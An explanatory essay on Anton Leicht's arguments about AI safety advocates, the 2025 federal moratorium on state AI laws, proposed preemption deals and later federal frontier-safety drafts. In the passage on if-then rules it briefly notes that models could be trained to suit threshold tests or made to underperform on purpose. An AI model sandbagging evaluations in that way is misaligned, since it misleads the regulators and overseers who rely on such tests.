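# Anton Leicht's critique of AI safety advocates in the fight over state AI laws

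## The 2025 moratorium fight and the lessons Leicht drew from it

In 2025 the United States Congress twice considered stopping states from regulating artificial intelligence. AI safety advocates, whose main concern is severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control, helped defeat both attempts. Anton Leicht also opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws, but he thought the advocates were drawing the wrong lessons from their win.

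Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and writes *Threading the Needle*, a Substack newsletter on the politics of AI. He previously worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, according to his Carnegie page.

The dispute is about preemption, when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress has often preempted states by replacing many local rules with one national rule, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for a number of years without putting federal rules in their place.

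The state bills that mattered most to safety advocates came from California and New York. California's SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its lighter successor, SB 53, passed the legislature in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety practices. New York's RAISE Act passed both chambers in June 2025. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, told The Up and Up that it requires the biggest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose serious incidents and hold back models that carry an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

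### From ten years to 99–1

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a "learning period" in May 2024. A year later House Republicans put a version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Under the text quoted in Hung (2026), *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The House text made a narrow exception for criminal laws and also exempted state laws that "facilitate" AI, as Alvarez (2025) notes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The bill passed the House by a single vote in May, and opposition to the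 provision only really picked up after that vote, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

Senate Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Every provision in such a bill has to bear on the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian decides whether it does. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband in underserved areas. Early wording might have let the Commerce Department withhold a state's share of the whole $42.5 billion programme. The parliamentarian approved the provision in late June, to general surprise, then reopened her decision a few days later. Under the revised text, states would face the condition only if they took money from a new $500 million fund. Insurance Journal (2025) described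 the penalty as exclusion from that fund only. On Obsolete's harsher reading, a state that took any of the new money would also put its share of the old money at risk. The offer would have tempted poor, rural states most. Montana's broadband allocation was about as large as New York's, but it equalled 22 percent of the state's budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York.

Removing the provision by amendment required the votes of every Democrat and four Republicans. By the last week of June, three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley, had reportedly signed a letter asking for its removal, and two more had voiced concern. Forty state attorneys general and more than 140 civil society groups had publicly opposed the moratorium. Opponents still feared that the Republican leadership would put it back in a final package of changes.

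On June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from AI imitations, and she wanted such laws exempted from the moratorium. The compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights in a person's name, voice and likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

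That night Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the new wording. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear almost all of its burden. A comma separated the burden condition from the list before it, which suggested that the condition applied to every item on the list. On their reading, the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably lose their protection. Even if a court later disagreed, companies could probably sue to block enforcement in the meantime. The R Street Institute, which supported the deal, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the text merely named examples of general laws that the moratorium would spare.

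On Monday advocacy groups passed LawAI's analysis to the Senate leadership. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium, called the burden clause a loophole, in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. At the same time, two figures on the populist right, the podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis, reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. Davis had gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). He also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral while the White House AI adviser David Sacks and others pushed for the moratorium.

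Blackburn's office then confirmed to Axios (2025) that the agreement was off. Late on Monday she joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment, and early on July 1 the Senate passed it 99 to 1.

The lopsided vote is weak evidence of how senators felt about state AI laws. Alvarez argues that the moratorium fell because of the contortions needed to fit it into a budget bill, and that the vote doesn't show that nearly all senators oppose such a ban. The events of the preceding week fit her reading. Until Monday night the outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, one of whom had just agreed to a version she could accept.

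### "A Moving Target"

In *A Moving Target*, written on the day of the vote, Leicht called the moratorium "inelegant and ineffective policy" and was glad it had failed. He reasoned that AI might require urgent action at any point, so a government should not bind itself in advance. But he also thought the fight had been much closer than the tally implied, and that the moratorium's opponents had made it harder for themselves because they could not say what broad programme of legislation they wanted the freedom to pass.

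He traced that gap to uncertainty about the technology. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models became dominant, the drafters added rules based on the amount of computing power used in training. Then developers began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, so training thresholds captured less of what mattered. SB 1047 also relied on such thresholds, and Leicht thought the leading models of mid-2025 would already have been hard to classify under it. He wrote that if the US government had asked him for an ideal AI policy, he could not have given a very strong answer himself.

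Leicht thinks waiting for clearer evidence does not solve this. Tracking where computing power goes reveals little, because the best chips serve almost any kind of AI. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to read, but they may show up only after a sudden jump in capability has made the matter urgent.

In the meantime, advocates offered measures that make sense whatever form AI takes, such as whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside testing of models. Leicht supports all of these but doubts that they are enough to sustain a political campaign, remarking that "We should at least…" is often a weak slogan. Politicians who want to make an issue their own usually want a solution that matches the problem. Someone who tells a legislator that AI is the biggest and riskiest thing ever to happen, and then asks for a reporting requirement, gives the legislator a reason to worry but very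 little to campaign on.

He also doubts that rules of this general kind can be extended to cover the larger problems. Legal liability, which seems to apply to any technology, works best when a court can tell who was responsible for a harm. AI agents that act on their own make that harder to determine.

The other route he considers is the if-then rule, a law that Congress passes now but that takes effect only once AI crosses a defined line. It is hard to measure when AI has crossed that line. If an expert panel decides, companies cannot know whether the law will apply to them. If a fixed set of tests decides, developers can train their models to suit the tests, or have the models underperform on purpose to stay below the line. Legislators also have little political reason to pass such a law, because they get little credit for one that by design does nothing for years.

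Some readers objected that many supporters are easiest to win over with the least ambitious programme. In an addendum, Leicht conceded that this holds for some "minimal" supporters. But he was concerned with champions, the few members who draft bills and work to raise an issue, and he still thought they needed a fuller solution to campaign on.

The distinction is fair, but the moratorium fight supports his case poorly. The moratorium's opponents won without a shared platform, because senators can agree to remove a provision without agreeing on what should replace it. His argument is stronger when applied to passing a law, which is harder. Even so, SB 1047, the more demanding California bill, was vetoed, while SB 53, which is close to the kind of small measure he thought uninspiring, found a sponsor and a majority within three months of the essay. Modest requests can evidently find champions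 in a state legislature, though this may not hold in Congress, where passing a law is harder.

### "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement"

Some advocates had concluded that they needed organised popular support of their own. By September 2025 the protest group PauseAI was gaining attention with a campaign against Google DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two early figures in the field, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Leicht had already warned against political opportunism that May in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he now argued that an organised popular campaign would probably do more harm than good, and he asked funders not to support one.

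His first reason follows from the July essay. People join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and judge its leaders by whether they stick to those demands. But useful AI safety policy changes with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be demanding something basically unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. There is no such measure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so leaders find it hard to justify a change of course to members, who can easily see it as betrayal.

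Leicht cites the campaign for Brexit as a movement that did well on a single demand but could not rally its supporters behind another. An otherwise sympathetic reader disagreed in the comments, writing that much of the same coalition had reassembled within a decade around similar grievances and the complaint that elites had thwarted Brexit. A populist movement can evidently survive by changing its demands. The reader also recognised that this hardly helps the AI safety advocates, because a movement that thrives by enlarging its demands is unlikely to settle on good policy.

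The second danger is that other causes will capture the movement. Arguments about loss of control over AI are complicated and have not caught on as a political platform, so organisers would have to recruit through fear for jobs, environmental worries or dislike of technology companies. Leicht expects those causes to take over, particularly with a populist presidential election due in 2028. Legislators could then satisfy the movement with any law that looked tough on AI, whether or not it reduced the dangers that concern safety advocates.

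PauseAI's leaders have since tried to prevent this. In their 2026 appeal for funding, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes accept that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", and choose an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. To prevent drift, local chapters sign a charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. The case for building a movement rests on legislators' incentives. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. This directly answers Leicht's preference for persuading experts and officials, because she was already persuaded and had still not acted. The safeguards are harder to assess, because capture is a problem for much bigger movements, and PauseAI's largest protest,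 which it describes as the largest on AI safety to date, drew 300 people.

Leicht's third argument, about authenticity, returns to the moratorium. He writes that Bannon and Blackburn channelled genuine popular opposition, and that the provision's supporters had no good reply to it. If safety organisations had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, those supporters could have traced the calls to interested donors and dismissed them as astroturfing, meaning organised support presented as spontaneous. A legislator who hears from 5,000 angry voters cares less about those voters than about the much larger public mood they seem to reflect, and they are no evidence of that mood if someone recruited them. Leicht adds that senior administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went. In a footnote, he suggests that the opposition escaped this charge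 in July only because PauseAI's part in it was so small beside Bannon's.

The record supports some of this. AP likewise attributes the result to conservative distrust of the technology industry. But the opposition was largely organised. Davis and Bannon asked their audience to make those calls, and professional advocates took LawAI's memo to the Senate leadership. The campaign's most visible organisers protected it because they had no tie to AI safety and had their own following. Leicht also writes in September that popular support "convinced 99 senators", which is hard to reconcile with his remark in July that the fight was closer than it looked.

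On the Monday of the compromise, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the AI safety world kept losing every major policy fight, and within a day he had to take it back. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published on July 4, he gave safety groups a good deal of credit but judged the vote a victory for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that spared laws on children and artists, and she turned against it when she learned that it might not spare them. Hashim bet that a moratorium aimed only at bills like SB 1047 would have passed.

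If Hashim is right, Leicht was too hopeful when he described the public as "already on its side" on AI safety. Support for protecting children and musicians is real, but a senator can satisfy it fully without doing anything for frontier safety, the policy aimed at the gravest risks. Leicht partly concedes this when he says that the safety case is not the main reason the public supports regulating AI. His advice still holds and may even be stronger, because advocates who depend on support that comes from other concerns have more reason not to damage it.

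The essay's angriest reply came from a commenter who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience. The commenter took Leicht to mean that a small group in San Francisco should decide who gets to discuss a threat to everyone's children, and asked which mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. Leicht answered that he objected only to professionals incubating public engagement as a strategy, not to people engaging with the issue. If the public concern is as strong as the commenter believed, he said, nobody needs to build a movement for it. This overlooks the difference between concern and organisation. Da Rui and Fournes describe worry about AI as widespread and almost entirely unorganised, so people who already care may still need someone to organise them.

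Leicht's last worry is that a protest that makes the news would shape what officials think of everyone who works on AI safety, including experts, because few people outside the field know its arguments. He recalls the damage done by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor to AI safety causes whose exchange collapsed in 2022. Research on other causes finds that radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable, but Leicht says this works only when the public can tell the two apart, and he doubts the public could if the same donors funded both.

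Later events offer some support to both sides of the dispute over whether a movement restrains its extremists or merely supplies them, but they don't settle it. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist from the group Stop AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported the episode and quoted Leicht's warning about "perceived crackpot protesters". It also quoted Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, who gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but her organisation's research credits the protests with making home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Insulate Britain is a single case, though, and its moderate allies were established groups, whereas Leicht argues that AI safety's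 moderates are little known. After a violent attack in 2026, which PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that part of the problem was that the field had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action.

Leicht recommends narrow organisations rather than a general movement. Each would speak for a particular group, such as workers or artists worried about copyright, and work on the AI issues that affect it. Such an organisation has its own cause to unite it, and its mistakes do not automatically count against AI safety. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Hashim writes in Transformer that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode and other organisations.

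## The deal Leicht proposed in autumn 2025, and the case against it

In October 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, published a draft federal bill. Unlike the moratorium, it offered safety advocates something in return for preemption. Ball had long worried that states would overregulate AI, but since leaving government he had grown more doubtful that Congress would agree to stop them. In *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional, he presented the draft as a modest first step.

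The bill would put two transparency duties on developers. A company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety and security framework stating which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and when it would stop training or releasing a model. A company with at least 25 million monthly users in the US, or one making language models mainly for children, would have to publish a model specification describing how it intends its models to behave and how it protects minors. Ball used two companies to explain the separate thresholds. Character.AI probably had enough users for its companion chatbots to need a specification, but was unlikely to spend enough on research to need a framework. Safe Superintelligence spent heavily on research and had no public product, so it would need a framework but not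 a specification.

In exchange, states could not place new duties on developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Ball's draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, limits this bar to rules on how developers build, train, evaluate and release models. States could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI and choose which systems their own agencies buy. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply to AI, as would the common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for harm. Ball was relying on those rules to hold companies accountable.

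The bar on state laws would lapse after three years while the transparency duties would stay, which favours safety advocates. But the duties are thin, because the draft would make a developer say when and how it will use outside evaluators without requiring it to use any. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For October 2025* (2025), liked Ball's basic reasoning but wanted something stronger, especially on third-party auditing. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, saw the draft as an attempt to split safety advocates from the alliance that had beaten the moratorium. He thought Republicans' real hostility was towards groups with more "woke" concerns, which made safety advocates plausible partners for a bargain.

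### "A Preemption Deal Worth Making"

A week after Ball's post, Leicht urged both camps to negotiate. He proposed a preemption deal, meaning narrow, strong federal frontier safety rules in exchange for broader preemption of state AI laws. The argument of Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* runs roughly as follows:

1. As AI's salience rises (as more voters notice it and care about it), regulation becomes more popular. This weakens the accelerationists, his name for those who want faster AI development and few regulatory barriers.

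2. Voters care about jobs and children, so their attention strengthens labour and child-safety groups much more than safety advocates.

3. Those groups helped to block a ban on state laws because it threatened everyone's plans. They have no such reason to support frontier safety rules.

4. When a bill nears passage, negotiators cut the clauses that have little support behind them.

5. Accelerationists and safety advocates will therefore both lose influence, and should settle while they still have some.

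Advocates who saw accelerationists losing ground had an obvious reason to hold out for better terms, but Leicht thought they were comparing themselves with the wrong rival. The public mood would help them in another fight like the one over SB 1047, but he expected Congress to spend more of its time on jobs and children.

His terms went further than Ball's. Ball's draft would mostly turn California's SB 53 into federal law, and Leicht did not think SB 53 was in enough danger for advocates to risk their alliances to protect it. He wanted at least "fairly hands-off pre-deployment testing" or light entity-based regulation, which applies to a whole company instead of particular models. The preemption would be selective but extend beyond frontier safety to other subjects where differing state laws seemed likely to burden developers. Advocates would also have to avoid adding provisions on current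 harms to please their allies, because each addition would make the deal less valuable to accelerationists. Congress could address those harms later.

Much of the urgency came from money. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors had launched Leading the Future, a $100 million political network, in August 2025. It worked mainly through a super-PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. Leicht put the accelerationist side's total super-PAC money at $200 million. He thought Leading the Future could do great damage without spending much of its money. It could phone congressional offices, remind them of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's feared super-PAC, and list the safety organisations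 it did not want them talking to. Since few voters care about frontier safety, most offices would have no reason to risk talking to those organisations.

A hypothetical child-safety bill shows how campaign money could affect the bargaining. Suppose the bill requires chatbot companies to verify users' ages and alert parents when a child mentions suicide. Safety advocates help promote it, and the sponsor adds a clause letting CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, examine the most capable models before release. Leading the Future cannot stop the bill, because few members would vote against protecting children to please a donor. But it can target the testing clause by telling wavering members that it will stay out of their races if the clause is removed. The sponsor, a few votes short, asks the child-safety groups whether they can accept the bill without the clause. They agree, because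 their own provisions are intact and refusing might sink the bill. The bill passes without the clause, and the safety advocates gain nothing from their work. Leicht feared that their allies might then decide that safety organisations attract hostile lobbyists, and start holding strategy calls without them.

He doubted that rival spending could prevent this. Safety donors could defend particular legislators, but they could not match Leading the Future everywhere, and many members would rather avoid an expensive fight over AI in their district, whoever won it. He also did not want advocates to wait for the November 2026 midterms. Even sympathetic Democrats would struggle to pass a partisan bill in the Senate. The new Congress would not sit until January 2027, a long time in AI development, and he expected the politics to be worse by then.

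Leicht wanted the talks to begin in private. Organisations with weaker ties to the existing alliance could signal that they were open to a deal, and researchers could publish a counterproposal to Ball's. More senior people would join if the prospects improved. Andreessen Horowitz and the safety organisations most committed to their allies would never have to endorse the result. They could "voice mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight it. Leicht thought accelerationists had accepted SB 53 in much the same way. He thought even failed talks would help, by showing accelerationists that safety advocates neither favoured every regulation nor opposed all preemption.

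### From The Curve to the leaked order

Leicht developed the idea in *A Coalition For The Future*, a guest essay about The Curve, a Berkeley conference of safety advocates, accelerationists, AI developers and policy experts. He wrote that few of the people he spoke to there would have refused to put such a "grand bargain" into law if they could. But each camp suspected the other of bad faith, and some wondered whether they could do better by tricking the other side first. Many had been on opposite sides of the SB 1047 fight. In the weeks after the conference, a public call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, confirmed what many observers feared about safety advocates. Angry posts about SB 53 and Anthropic, the AI developer closest to the safety camp, made others doubt that accelerationists wanted to compromise.

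By late November, Republicans were trying to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* cited a poll in which 57 percent of voters opposed the attempt. Leading the Future had begun a three-week, $10 million campaign for preemption. It had also chosen its first electoral target, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht found the choice puzzling because it gave Bores national publicity, cast him as a defender against big technology companies, and showed opponents that Leading the Future would attack even a legislator whom most of them considered moderate.

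The safety side now had political money too. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched Public First, which planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections, according to Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes Public First as a nonprofit alongside two super-PACs that back candidates in both parties.

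Leicht put the two sides' combined commitments at $150 million and regretted that they would spend much of it fighting each other. Still, he rated counter-spending more highly than he had in October, writing that the new group could offset much of Leading the Future's spending, pay for advertisements against legislators who voted for preemption, and give accelerationists a reason to back down. Eth was more optimistic and thought that, on balance, the two efforts might even strengthen those who wanted regulation. If either is right, the phone call to a congressional office is less frightening than it was, and advocates have less need of a deal to protect them from it.

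A draft executive order against state AI laws had also leaked. It would have created a task force to challenge such laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration judged onerous. Leicht called it a "forcing function" because it made waiting less comfortable. Until then, opponents of preemption had been content to wait, and Congress had felt no pressure to act while states kept legislating. He saw little other reason to leak the order while members were still drafting legislation. He expected any law Congress passed to contain real federal rules, because even accelerationist operatives publicly conceded that Congress would not pass broad preemption with nothing in return.

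Leicht accepted that time was against the accelerationists. But he thought delay would only stop them from getting what they wanted, without passing any frontier safety rules. If advocates could win something by making concessions, he wrote, they might do better to take it than to let the matter drop.

### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, read the same leaked order and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI #143* he called it a declaration of war and wrote that the people behind it "never wanted a win-win deal". The draft included a complaint about SB 53, even though David Sacks of the White House had said that law would be acceptable as a federal framework. It also contained no federal safety rules, only a promise to work on some. Leicht may have been right about the tactic, but making a threat like this is a poor way to convince people that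 you will keep a bargain.

Mowshowitz also worried that once a deal preempted state laws, most of the power would pass to the president and federal agencies. They could ignore the safety rules, or enforce them only against companies they disliked, and updating the rules would take another act of Congress. He could see a case for two or three years of preemption if it came with strong transparency rules, but not for ten.

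Ball's draft stays within that limit, but it leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission. When Congress took over food labelling from the states, it wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). A similar provision for AI would be a partial remedy, since it would let a state sue a developer when the federal government would not. Neither Ball's draft nor Leicht's essay includes one.

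Some advocates would rather keep the laws they have. In June, before Leicht's proposal, the law professor Salib (2025) argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that supporters of safety rules should take good state bills when they are available, because Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI safety soon and could preempt the states later if their laws became a mess. Salib was opposing preemption without federal safety rules, so his argument does not apply directly to a deal that enacts both together. It does show what advocates would be risking, since by October they had SB 53 and were waiting for New York's governor to decide on the RAISE Act, while the federal rules existed only in proposals.

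However, state laws can be less secure than they look. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount how Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred such state rules and replaced them with a much weaker federal standard. The leaked order suggests that state AI laws are vulnerable too. In October Leicht had thought SB 53 was so safe that protecting it would be worth little to advocates. The White House's drafted attack on SB 53 made a federal version more valuable to them, but it also made the other side harder to trust.

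Shakeel Hashim replied to Leicht most directly, in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought the super-PAC threat was overblown, since there was little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections and its influence was arguably mostly marketing. This does not help Hashim's case much, because the phone call Leicht imagines is also marketing, and it works if legislators believe the threat, whether or not the money would have beaten them.

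His point about allies is stronger. Deserting them would confirm the suspicion that AI safety people are conniving and close to industry, and would make later coalitions harder to build. Hashim agreed with Leicht that other concerns would probably drown out frontier safety, but thought this would make advocates need their allies more. Leicht's answer was that these allies would not fight for frontier clauses anyway. That may well be true, but they had just helped to defeat the moratorium, and advocates might need them to defeat the next one. Leicht's advice about alibis makes the problem worse, because once he had recommended token objections in a public newsletter, any safety group that objected mildly to a deal would have seemed to be following his advice.

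A preemption law passed outside the budget process would also need 60 votes in the Senate, including seven Democrats by the count of Charlie Bullock of LawAI. Hashim expected Democrats to demand exemptions for subjects such as child safety, and each exemption to lose Republican votes. Leicht's answer was to add something for "at least one lawmaker or two" and to move other concerns into separate bills, which would still leave several Democrats to win over. They also seem to have little reason to accept Ball's list, which would stop states from making developers guard against algorithmic discrimination, which many Democrats care about preventing.

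Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argued that preemption should cover narrow, well-understood kinds of state law, and only about as much ground as the federal policy that comes with it. He thought Congress should decide that nobody ought to regulate a particular area before it bars state regulation there without replacing it. He also thought Congress should leave room to adjust the line between state and federal power over time, because nobody can draw it correctly while a technology is new. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress took charge of interstate wholesale sales in 1935 but left retail sales to the states. Even the airline deregulation of 1978, which barred states from regulating fares and routes, left them in charge of matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

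Leicht's formula breaks the rule on scope because he wanted the preemption to be broader than the safety rules. Ball's draft does the same, but Bullock thought it struck roughly the right balance. He did think its mental health category was much too broad, and that even three years might be too long, pointing out that ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier. He took no position on whether the trade was worth making.

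Hashim's counter-offer fits Bullock's rules better. Congress would pass frontier safety rules on transparency, a legal basis for CAISI and perhaps testing, and would preempt state laws on those subjects only. This would spare the allies, but it is less clear what accelerationists would gain. Colorado's AI Act, a main target of their complaints, deals with discrimination and would survive. Accelerationists might have conceded more later, however. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress tends to act when an industry fears the spread of state rules more than any single federal one. In September 2025 they saw little sign of that spread. States had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, and only Colorado had put sweeping duties on developers. If more states had followed Colorado, companies might have offered more for preemption, though Leicht would answer that by then the companies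 would be dealing with labour and child-safety groups.

Leicht's account of how clauses get dropped from bills also fits his own deal, though none of these critics applied it that way. Suppose the deal reaches the Senate a few votes short. The industry wants preemption, the undecided senators want protection for children, and only safety advocates insist on testing models before release. The easiest way to find the missing votes is to swap the testing rule for a child-safety exemption. Safety advocates could then turn against the bill, but they would already have fallen out with the groups they needed to defeat it. The June compromise between Blackburn and Cruz had followed the same pattern.

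## What happened next, and how his forecasts fared

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. In early December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the sponsors for again offering no meaningful federal standard in return. The article said this had united child-safety groups, safety advocates, Bannon's wing of the right and left-wingers such as Senator Bernie Sanders against the sponsors, and predicted that the industry would have to concede far more in a third round. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, had already endorsed a framework that would have looked too expansive six months earlier.

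President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national framework. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), overriding state laws would still take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of government involved. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since that December. In late November 2026, it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

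The White House also sent Congress legislative recommendations. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes the main request, that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Blackburn's deal with Cruz had collapsed over very similar wording. Just Security explains that the phrase comes from a constitutional doctrine under which courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Congress may use that test, but states would have little idea which of their laws would survive it.

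### Two essays from the spring

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. Leicht had warned in 2025 that popular politics would produce such demands, and he discussed the bill in two essays.

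In *Press Play To Continue*, he argued that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He thought AI development was going rather well compared with how it might have gone. There was little "compute overhang", meaning spare computing power that could make progress jump once developers used it. Several companies were competing, and liberal democracies controlled the supply of chips. He thought stopping and restarting would probably make these conditions worse. He also expected any pause Congress could pass to fall well short of what safety advocates wanted, because it would bind only the United States and lack export controls or limits on how companies use their models internally. He proposed transparency rules instead, then outside audits, then targeted laws for whatever risks remained.

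In a point-by-point rebuttal, a pause supporter rejected the idea that a pause would deal a new hand, arguing that its purpose is to gain time to improve the situation. The supporter added that it would matter little who controlled the chips if the race was likely to end in extinction whoever led it. The rebuttal was strongest on Leicht's alternative to a pause. One reason to audit an AI system is to learn whether it is too dangerous, and Leicht had not explained what should happen if it is.

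Leicht conceded that he had not developed the comparison well. He then argued more fully that a pause would wreck the finances behind the current build-out without ending the demand for advanced AI, so people would pursue it by other routes, some chosen to escape the pause. His critic also expected national security officials to resist a pause that bound only America, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this scenario required a movement strong enough to push a pause through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it.

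His prediction about export controls already looks doubtful, because the Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws. But the bill is a first draft, and Leicht himself describes how clauses disappear, so the ban's inclusion is only weak evidence against his prediction.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argued more generally that once voters care about an AI issue, politicians attach it to whatever they were already fighting about, and the state of the economy affects the result more than the merits of the policy. He thought some causes should seek public attention anyway. Large-scale redistribution after job losses could never pass without it, so supporters should have sensible proposals ready, such as higher corporate income taxes instead of a narrow tax on AI usage.

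He thought frontier safety was different because a nearly right rule could do harm, for example by leading companies to keep their best models for internal use. He therefore suggested that both industry and safety donors spend their political money to keep politicians from taking up the issue, at least while officials worked on it in the run-up to the next presidential election. He admitted that this would delay the public's say, an objection that "keeps me up, too", but argued that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. He also warned companies that if they refused every compromise, safety advocates would have good reason to stir up public anger.

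He also repeated his July 2025 complaint that the moratorium's opponents had no shared programme. In June, Congress produced a concrete proposal that they could disagree about.

### The Great American AI Act

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes how the Trump administration, after months of dismissing the national security risks of AI, ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber abilities before release. Senior officials even considered compulsory licensing. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, citing Mythos.

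They published a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft applies to developers with revenue above $50 million whose models take more than 10^26 computational operations to train, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's uses, risks and safeguards by the time they deploy it. They would also have to tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

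The largest developers would have to publish a framework explaining when they consider a risk catastrophic, how they reduce it, and how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would have to review it every year. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, they would have to hire a licensed outside auditor to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. The auditor would see unredacted material, and CAISI could order extra audits after an incident. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately.

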